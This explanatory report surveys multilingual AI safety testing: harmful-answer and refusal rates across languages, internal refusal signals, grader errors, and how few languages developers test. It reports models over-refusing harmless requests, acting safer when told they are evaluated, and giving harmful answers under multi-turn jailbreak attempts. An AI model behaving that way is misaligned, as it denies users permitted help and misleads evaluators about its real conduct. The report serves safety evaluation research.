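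Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave harmful answers most often in English. Grok models' rate of harmful answers averaged 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier studies would predict. The reversal of that pattern is less widespread than 22 configurations would imply, because 16 of them are Grok models and four are DeepSeek at different settings. But a similar reversal appeared on a second set of requests, this time including eight GPT configurations.

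Failure to understand the requests does not seem to explain why Grok looked safer in Bengali. The researchers had another model look for signs of incomprehension, and it found them in only 2.2% of Grok's responses. Correcting for these changed the harmful rate by less than a percentage point. When the researchers read 300 of the responses themselves, they found that Grok complied in detail in English and refused briefly in the low-resource languages.

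To separate the possible causes of a harmful answer, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. They modelled the probability that model j answers request i safely in language L as

p(safe) = σ(α_i × [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

where σ again converts the result into a probability. The first bracket describes the model. θ is its general tendency to answer safely, and δ is an adjustment for how it behaves in this language. The second bracket describes the difficulty of answering safely. β is the difficulty of the request in English, γ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole, and τ is the extra difficulty of this request in this language. α measures how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

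If α is 1 and the first bracket exceeds the second by 2, the model answers safely 88% of the time. If τ is 1 point higher in Swahili and nothing else changes, the rate falls to 73%. A language can therefore have an ordinary average but a few requests on which models fail unusually often. Zhang and colleagues found such requests mainly in the lower-resource languages and about physical harms, such as theft and weapons.

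Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, found that directly translated requests rarely got harmful answers in any language. They tested seven commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu, and graded the answers by hand. Only DeepSeek's share of harmful answers exceeded 10%, reaching 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Language had no significant effect on the share of harmful answers for any single model or for all models together (p = 0.089). It did affect the type of answer (p < 0.001) when they counted irrelevant answers separately from harmless ones.

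The study was too small to rule out a moderate gap. It used 47 requests, chosen for the quality of their machine translations. A model that gave no harmful answers in English and five in isiZulu would have a gap of nearly 11 points, but the difference would not quite be statistically significant (p = 0.056). English also had the lowest rate of harmful answers in every model. The results are good evidence that these models don't have the very large gaps seen in 2023, but not that they have no gap of a few points.

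### Weak refusal signals inside models

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of four open-weight models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, instead of grading their answers. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions, then wrote second versions of the questions with local expressions and references.

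At each layer, a model represents a prompt as a long list of numbers. Oppong and colleagues averaged these lists for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for safe English prompts. The result, r_English, is a direction that earlier research had linked to refusal. They calculated r_other in the same way for each African language and measured how much of the English signal it retained:

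retained share = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding up the products. If r_English is (10, 0) and r_other is (1, 5), the retained share is 10 / 100, or 10%. These are the results for the corrected translations at layer 16 of three of the models:

| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
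| Llama | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

A negative share means harmful prompts moved the model slightly away from the English refusal direction. Only Llama in Swahili retained more than a tenth of the signal. Native speakers also found that Llama refused harmful requests better in Swahili than in the other three languages. The versions with local expressions gave similar results, so unfamiliar cultural references cannot be the main cause.

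The retained share can miss a strong separation between harmful and safe prompts. In the example above, the model separates them by 5 units, but in a direction that the measure does not count. The table also lacks a well-resourced language other than English, such as French, to show what a normal value would be. The Amharic result is especially uncertain because the models split Amharic words into many small fragments. Oppong and colleagues call their evidence correlational, since they did not change the signal to see whether refusals changed with it.

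*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures* instead attributes the failures to models that detect harm but do not act on it. Its researchers scored requests in the other languages along the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in high-resource languages. In most of the 23 languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a harmless one more than 85% of the time.

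The two findings are partly compatible. If harmful requests in another language score 1 on average and harmless ones 0, the two groups are easy to tell apart as long as scores vary little within each. But if the same gap in English is 10, the signal in the other language might be too weak to trigger a refusal. A small gap cannot explain the negative shares, which mean that harmful prompts scored lower than safe ones on average. The studies used different prompts and languages, and nobody has yet shown which of these differences matters.

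Weak signals are also consistent with Marx and Dunaiski's finding that harmful answers were rare. The commercial models they tested may have had more safety training in other languages than the small open-weight ones, or separate filters. A model with a weak English-like signal may still refuse for other reasons, and a model that fails to refuse may still not produce anything harmful. The invented figures below assume that a model gives an irrelevant answer whenever it doesn't understand the request.

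| Requests understood | Refusals among those understood | All requests refused | Harmful answers | Irrelevant answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| 10% | 80% | 8% | 2% | 90% |

From the top row to the bottom, refusals almost disappear, while the share of harmful answers rises and then falls below its starting point. A low rate of harmful answers in a language the model barely understands is therefore not evidence that its safety training works. As the model improves in that language, its answers could become more harmful before they become safer.

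### Harmless requests and useful answers

*TukaBench* (2026) tested how models respond to harmless requests in English and six African languages. The models refused many of them, often close to half, possibly because they reacted to alarming words instead of the meaning of the request. Off-target or incoherent answers were more common in the African languages, but refusals differed less clearly between languages. The refusal rate is far above Anthropic's 0.06%, but the two tests used different requests, and a test with many alarming words will produce more refusals.

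An answer can also be fluent and address the question but still be wrong. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B generated answers for Hausa speakers that described toxic local products as safe for people. A test of refusals would miss this because the questions did not ask for help causing harm. A February 2026 system card from Anthropic includes a separate section on factual honesty in several languages.

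In the institutes' joint test, models generally gave reasons or legal alternatives when they refused requests in any of the ten languages, but the Farsi annotators found this supporting information better in English. The models mixed languages in their answers except when responding in English or French. Answers in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili more often contained invented or meaningless text.

Even capable models may correct users less in some languages. The Week's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* reports that Anthropic analysed more than 300,000 conversations with three Claude models from May 2026. The Decoder reports that Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, and more often questioned assumptions and corrected details in English and Russian. Part of the difference may arise because Hindi and Russian speakers use the models for different things. But if it remains when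 the questions are the same, Claude would be less likely to correct a Hindi speaker's mistaken belief about a medicine than an English speaker's.

### Why safety is harder to measure

Each XCOPA question has a fixed correct answer, whereas scoring a safety test requires judging whether a free-form answer would help someone do harm. Researchers usually leave this judgement to another language model, which may be weak in the language being tested.

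When Vij and colleagues compared an automatic grader with human annotators, the two disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In English, Swahili, Malay and Cantonese, they disagreed on no more than 5%. The grader was thus not consistently worse in languages with less text. Often the model gave a warning followed by the harmful information, and the grader accepted the answer because of the warning. The annotators may also have made mistakes, since most languages had few of them.

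Disagreement on this scale can reverse a comparison. If h is the true share of harmful answers, m the share of those that the grader misses, and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly calls harmful, then

measured harmful rate = h × (1 − m) + (1 − h) × f

Suppose a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers in every language. In English, 10% of a model's answers are harmful and the grader misses 10% of those, so the measured rate is 9.9%. In another language, 20% of the answers are harmful but the grader misses 60% of those, so the measured rate is 8.8%. The second language looks safer although its true rate is twice as high. The grader would disagree with a perfect human judge on 12.8% of answers in that language, which is less than the disagreement found for Japanese or Telugu in the joint test. The institutes' acceptability rates avoid this problem because they use the human labels.

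Some model graders agree closely with people. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, human evaluators judged 300 responses in ten languages and agreed with GPT-5.2 on whether a response was safe in 93% to 97% of cases. But native speakers judged only the Chinese, Thai and Bengali responses. The evaluators read the other non-English responses through Google Translate, which can turn clumsy or ambiguous text into clear English, so the check is weakest for languages such as Javanese and Swahili.

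*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a survey of 33 papers that use language models as graders, found that many relied on a single grader and that checks by people were often inadequate. A grader's reliability also depends on what it judges. Graders in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) agreed fairly well on whether an answer was a refusal but poorly on whether it was culturally sensitive.

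Oppong and colleagues considered automatic graders too unreliable for the languages they studied, so they calculated the probability each model assigned to standard refusals such as "I'm sorry" and its equivalents. The probability averaged about 1%, but this is not the refusal rate, because a model can refuse in many other words. The results by language include no English figure for comparison.

Irrelevant answers are hard to grade for safety even when the grader reads the language perfectly. In the joint test, one model answered a Telugu question about a person's parents with an incoherent biography, then switched to English and wrote about an American film star. The answer revealed no private information, so a grader with only the labels "safe" and "unsafe" would mark it safe. The annotators added a "not applicable" label for such cases. *TukaBench* reports off-target answers separately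 for the same reason. Igbo had many more of them than Chichewa, although both languages are in the benchmark's lowest resource group, so comparing only their harmful or refusal rates would be misleading.

Low ability can also look like good behaviour on some requests. A model may fail to reproduce a copyrighted text in Yoruba because it is unable to, rather than because it refuses. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* excluded 25 copyright requests from its results because they turned out to measure ability instead of safety.

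What counts as harmful can also vary by place. The Cantonese annotators in the joint test worked in Canada and judged the answers by the situation of Hong Kong immigrants there. One prompt concerned copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The poem's Canadian copyright had expired in 2016, so the request was no longer a violation, and the right answer changed even though the translation was faithful.

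Models may also behave better when they detect a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) compared four open-weight models in English and five Indian languages. Telling a model that it was being evaluated, rather than in ordinary use, raised refusals of harmful requests by 10.6 points in English and by an average of 14.4 in the Indian languages. If models detect tests without being told, safety results could overstate everyday refusals more in Hindi or Telugu than in English. However, Gemma 3's refusal rate changed less in every Indian language than in English, and in Telugu and Kannada it already refused over 90% of harmful requests without being told it was being evaluated.

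### Whether capability scores predict safety

If XCOPA or PAWS-X scores predicted safety, developers could use them to find the languages that most need attention. None of the safety studies above tests whether they do, because none compares its results with a model's commonsense or paraphrase scores by language.

Commonsense scores and safety behaviour are plausibly connected, because a model has to understand a request to recognise that it is dangerous. Languages with little training text also tend to have both lower commonsense scores and fewer refusals. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which models followed instructions less reliably and gave more unsafe answers in languages with less training text. But the shortage of text could cause both problems, so commonsense scores might not predict refusals among languages with similar amounts of text.

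Other results suggest that a model's ability in a language is only weakly related to its safety in that language. Grok's rate of harmful answers was highest in English, where models usually score best on ability tests. In the 23-language study, most models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones in languages where they often failed to refuse the harmful ones. Higher ability may also make harmful answers more useful to the person asking. Marx and Dunaiski, for example, found that models gave irrelevant answers in low-resource languages.

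Zhang and colleagues come closest to a direct test, but they measured the quality of the translated requests, not the models' ability. Although severe mistranslations produced some of the most extreme values of τ, the extra difficulty of a request in a particular language, translation quality explained only about 1% of its variation. Most of the variation must therefore have other causes, and the researchers suggest that some dangerous concepts carry over poorly between languages or cultures.

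A proper test of whether ability in a language affects safety would run the same models on a parallel commonsense benchmark and a safety test in the same languages, with native speakers grading the answers. It would need to report refusals, harmful answers and irrelevant answers separately, because higher ability could make some of these more common and others less common. It would also need to compare languages within each model. Newer models tend to have both higher benchmark scores and more safety training, so scores and safety could rise together across models even if ability in a language had no effect on safety.

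## Why safety tests in a few languages can overstate coverage

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview's refusals in seven languages, but people write to such models in many more. Safety coverage is the range of languages and uses for which a test gives evidence about a model's behaviour. To get from "safe in the tested languages" to "safe in every language the model serves", a developer needs three further premises:

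- The tested languages represent the others.
- The test requests, usually translated from English, capture the harms that matter to speakers of each language.
- The graders recognise harmful answers equally well in every language.

### Which languages researchers test

In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025), Yong, Ermis and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024. They searched one family of language-technology conferences and workshops for abstracts containing "safe" or "safety", then dropped the 28% of papers that were about something else. English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language. English-only papers outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024.

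Smaller languages mostly appeared in broad studies with little detail on each one. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages. Of the English-only papers, 50.6% never named the language studied, so readers could mistake a finding about English for one about language models in general. The search may have missed some work in other languages, such as hate speech studies whose abstracts do not mention safety.

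*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 37 benchmarks, of which 27 are about safety and ten measure ability. Eight of the safety benchmarks cover a single language: two each for English, Chinese and Bengali, and one each for Arabic and Polish.

| Feature | Safety benchmarks, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Focus mainly on low-resource languages | 7 |
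| Make no allowance for dialects or for mixing languages | 18 |
| Systematically measure refusals of harmless requests | 5 |
| Report use in a working product | 1 |

Some of these counts depend on judgement. When the second author rescored 12 of the benchmarks, the two authors' scores matched exactly only 51% of the time, though 92% were within one point on a three-point scale.

Nine of the ten ability benchmarks focus on low-resource languages. Mustafa and Wu included them partly as examples of methodology, so the benchmarks are not a fair sample, but they show that researchers can build tests in these languages.

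Developers' own reports also cover few languages. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* found safety results in more than one language for only 4 of 23 recent model releases: Tiny Aya, Command A, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. *RedVox* (2026) found documented safety evaluations for 11 of 38 speech models, the broadest covering eight languages.

### Whether the tested languages represent the others

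Developers tend to test languages with plenty of text and many users, which are also the ones most likely to get safety training. A good result in French may therefore reflect safety training that the model has not had in Hausa.

Newer models may transfer safety training across languages better. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) repeated MultiJail, an earlier test with 315 harmful requests in ten languages, on 13 models, most of them from 2025 and 2026. In the original test, models gave harmful answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. In the repeat, the rates were 24.5% in the low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and 22.2% in the high-resource ones (English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese).

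The average gap of 2.3 points conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Low-resource rate minus high-resource rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| EXAONE 3.5, 7.8 billion parameters | +9.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | +17.4 |

Small models from 2024 have the two largest gaps, which fits the claim that newer models do better. But Mistral Large 3 is recent, so being new does not guarantee good transfer. The three low-resource languages also have many millions of speakers each and have been in this public test for years. Developers may have worked on them directly, and if so, a small gap in Swahili would be weak evidence of a small gap in Twi.

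Studies of models' internal workings also suggest that refusal behavior transfers across languages to varying degrees. Earlier research had found that the internal direction linked to refusal works almost perfectly across languages, but the only truly low-resource language it tested was Yoruba, where transfer was limited. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Directions taken from languages in which the model was at least partly safe worked broadly in others, while those from the least safe languages did not reliably change refusals in any language tested. The study used only one model, but its results suggest that transfer is weakest where safety is already poor.

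Weak ability probably limits harm in languages such as Ekpeye, where the best models do little better than guess on everyday questions and so cannot give useful instructions for a crime. But few of the languages that researchers test are now like this, and the protection disappears as models improve. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) cites results for GPT-4 in which low-resource languages had more irrelevant answers and also more harmful ones. Weak ability also does not protect people from wrong answers to innocent questions.

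Safety tests can miss kinds of use as well as languages. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, point out that Marx and Dunaiski, who found few harmful answers to single translated requests, also tested attempts spread over several turns of conversation. In those tests, about 42% to 71% of answers in low-resource languages were harmful, depending on the model and language. Onuoha and colleagues suggest that developers fixed the weakness that was easiest to test. Without an English figure for comparison, the range is evidence of a gap between single-request and multi-turn tests rather than between languages.

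### Whether translated tests capture the harms that matter

Even a perfect translation of an English safety test covers only the harms its writers thought of. Mustafa and Wu describe IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark with seven local categories, including regional separatism and distortions of Pancasila, the state's founding philosophy. Models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese.

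A benchmark's overall description can also hide gaps in one language. Onuoha and colleagues audited 20 datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French, checking each language separately. They found no natively written material on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili. One 2026 project used the same translation process for both languages. The Swahili text easily met the project's quality threshold, but part of the Hausa text did not.

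Lee and colleagues separated the effects of language and local setting. They wrote 670 harmful requests in four versions, combining English or Korean with American or Korean places and institutions. Graders scored the answers from 0 to 100, giving more weight to more dangerous details. When another 565 requests with no local references were included, scores across 14 models averaged 10.2 points lower in Korean than in English. A Korean setting lowered scores by another 4.5 points on average. In this study, English results overstated the danger in Korean, so an untested language is not necessarily less safe.

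That result depended on tricks such as role-play, which many of the requests used. Without the tricks, the Korean advantage shrank for closed models and reversed for open ones. The researchers suggest the tricks may have been tuned to English.

The most severe harms are much the same everywhere. Instructions for making a weapon, for example, are dangerous in any language. This is a good reason to start with translated requests about severe harms, which also allow direct comparison between languages. The argument is weaker for harassment or incitement, which depend on local insults and politics. Even for severe harms, the risk can depend on the setting. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, an answer that would be low-risk elsewhere could give an attacker real help in a country with few controls on biological materials.

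Locally written tests also have limits. For one benchmark that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, professional translators were paid $19 to $54 an hour to adapt prompts into 28 languages. An Arabic benchmark had contributors from eight countries, but about two thirds were from Egypt. A practical compromise is to use a shared set of translated prompts and add requests written by speakers of each language.

### Whether the graders work equally well

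A guard model that works well in English can fail in another language used by the same community. In a Singaporean test that Mustafa and Wu describe, WildGuard's F1 score for detecting harmful content was 78.9% in Singlish, the local English-based creole, and 2.3% in Tamil. F1 combines how much harmful content a system catches with how often its warnings are right. WildGuard's developers had tested it only in English, so the Tamil score is a fairer criticism of using the model in Tamil than of the model itself.

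Performance drops less for general-purpose models. Lee and colleagues measured how closely 14 of them agreed with human graders, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.80 on the original English requests and 0.65 on their Korean translations. Thirteen of the 14 agreed less with the graders on the translations, though the small sample makes each figure uncertain.

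This premise is easier to fix than the other two. Developers can have native speakers grade a sample in each language, estimate how often the automatic grader makes mistakes in that language, and correct the measured rates. But this requires native speakers of every tested language, which is one reason tests cover few languages.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a model serves fifty languages. It gives harmful answers to 1% of harmful requests in the ten languages its developer tests, and to 6% in the other forty. The tested languages account for 90% of use, and harmful requests are spread across languages in proportion to use.

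average over languages = (10 × 1% + 40 × 6%) / 50 = 5%

average over use = 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.5%

| Figure | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Reported rate | 1% | Describes the ten tested languages |
| Average over use | 1.5% | Estimates the total number of harmful answers |
| Average over languages | 5% | Shows how the model does in a typical language, however few people use it |
| Worst language | at least 6% | Shows the risk to the least protected speakers, and to everyone if attackers choose the language |

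Out of 100,000 harmful requests, 90,000 are in tested languages and get 900 harmful answers. The other 10,000 are in untested languages and get 600. Untested languages account for a tenth of the requests but two fifths of the harmful answers.

Neither average shows when one language has a much higher rate than the others. Suppose one of the forty untested languages has a rate of 25% and the other 39 average about 5.5%. The average over languages is still 5%, and if the forty are used equally, the average over use is still 1.5%. Reporting the highest rate for any language would reveal the problem only if the developer tested that language.

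Yong and colleagues found that the choice of summary score can change which model looks safest. They took harmlessness scores for older models in ten languages from an earlier study and also reported each model's lowest score.

| Model | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (2022) | 85.6 | 62.6 (Bengali) |
| PaLM 2 | 82.2 | 70.1 (Japanese) |
| Vicuna | 69.3 | 18.4 (Bengali) |

ChatGPT has the best average across languages, but PaLM 2 does best when each model is judged by its worst language. Vicuna did badly in Bengali, which its average does not show.

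A worst-language figure needs enough requests behind it. Even if a model passes all 100 tests in a language, it may still have a failure rate of about 3%. The upper limit, at 95% confidence, is the rate p at which 100 passes in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 requests without a failure in each language, or 15,000 across fifty languages. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Llama had no failures on 75 English requests, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 3.9%. These limits assume that the grader catches every harmful answer. If it misses half of them, 100 requests with no recorded failures are consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%.

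Chance can also make the model's failure rate in the worst language look higher than it is. If a model fails on exactly 1% of requests in each of fifty languages and the developer tests 100 requests per language, there is about a 60% chance that the measured failure rate will be 4% or more in at least one language. The developer should therefore test the worst language again with new requests before publishing its failure rate.

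### Choosing which languages to test

It is natural to start with the languages most users speak. In the hypothetical example, the ten main languages still produce 900 of the 1,500 harmful answers, so even a small improvement there would help many people. But the number of users is a poor reason to stop there, because bringing the rate in the other forty down to 1% would prevent 500 harmful answers, while halving the rate in the main ten would prevent 450.

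Current use is also an imperfect guide to need, since people may switch to English because the model works badly in their own language. Other ways of choosing have different blind spots:

| Choose languages by | Main advantage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of speakers or users | Covers the most people | Small languages that attackers may choose |
| Script | Finds filters that fail on unfamiliar writing | Differences between languages with the same script |
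| Family | Tests how far safety training carries between unrelated languages | Differences within a family |
| Amount of training data | Directs attention to languages where refusals are often weak | Failures in well-resourced languages |
| Expected weakness | Finds the most failures for the effort | How the model does in a typical language |

Models can perform very differently on languages that share a script or family. They handle Yoruba far better than Ekpeye, for example, though the two languages are related and both use Latin letters. Safety can also vary between scripts of the same language. Yong and colleagues cite a study in which models were safe when people wrote Arabic in Arabic script but not when they wrote it in Latin letters, as many do online. The amount of training data in a language can be a misleading guide too. PaLM 2 did worst in Japanese, and Grok models gave harmful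 answers most often in English.

Testing the languages where a developer expects trouble finds problems quickly, but those languages will usually have a higher failure rate than the rest. To estimate the rate across all untested languages, the developer needs to pick some of them at random. If 8 of 40 languages have a serious problem, a random sample of ten will include at least one of them about 92% of the time. If only one language has the problem, a sample of that size will miss it 75% of the time. A sensible plan would therefore test the most used languages, the ones most likely to fail, and a few chosen at random.

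In a July 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a tiered approach to testing models across languages for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber risks. Priority languages would get full testing, and developers would choose them by number of speakers, the presence of likely attackers, variety of language families and scripts, and available resources. Additional languages would get basic testing, and low-resource languages would get a minimum safety check and targeted research. The brief does not name the languages or define the minimum check.

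Under these tiers, testers pay the least attention to languages where the Forum acknowledges that safety training can be weakest. The Forum partly makes up for this by recommending that testers cover more languages when they try to get around a model's safeguards, because attackers can use any language, however few people normally use it.

For severe risks, the Forum wants testers to measure how much a model adds to what someone could do without it, not just how often it refuses. English tests may underestimate this if important technical knowledge is mainly available in another language. Each test needs people who know both the language and the technical field, and few people do. Testers must also keep the requests confidential, which limits their use of outside translators and translation services.

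### What developers should disclose

Readers can't judge safety coverage without knowing which languages a model serves. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) examined five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found no complete list of supported languages in the providers' documentation. Peppin and colleagues note that people rely on Mistral's models in many more languages than the few the company claims to support. A useful list would therefore separate the languages the developer supports, those included in safety training, those it tested, and those people use.

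For each tested language, the developer should publish how many requests it used, whether native speakers wrote or checked them, and how well the grader agreed with people. It should report the rates of harmful answers, wrongful refusals and irrelevant answers separately, with margins of error. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends separate results by type of harm and, where relevant, by dialect or script, instead of a single overall score.

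Yong and colleagues call for disclaimers that warn speakers of the risk when a model has had no safety training in their language. A disclaimer should also cover missing tests, since a model may have had safety training in a language without anyone checking the result. For the hypothetical model, it could read: "We tested ten languages, which account for 90% of use. We have not tested the other forty and do not know whether safeguards work as well in them." Naming the forty languages and listing any tests planned for them would make the disclaimer more useful.

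Naming untested languages might help attackers decide where to look, but they can already try different languages easily, while ordinary users have no practical way to measure a failure rate. A developer that finds a serious weakness in one language could fix it before publishing the details. That would justify briefly delaying that one result, but not letting readers assume the tests covered every language.
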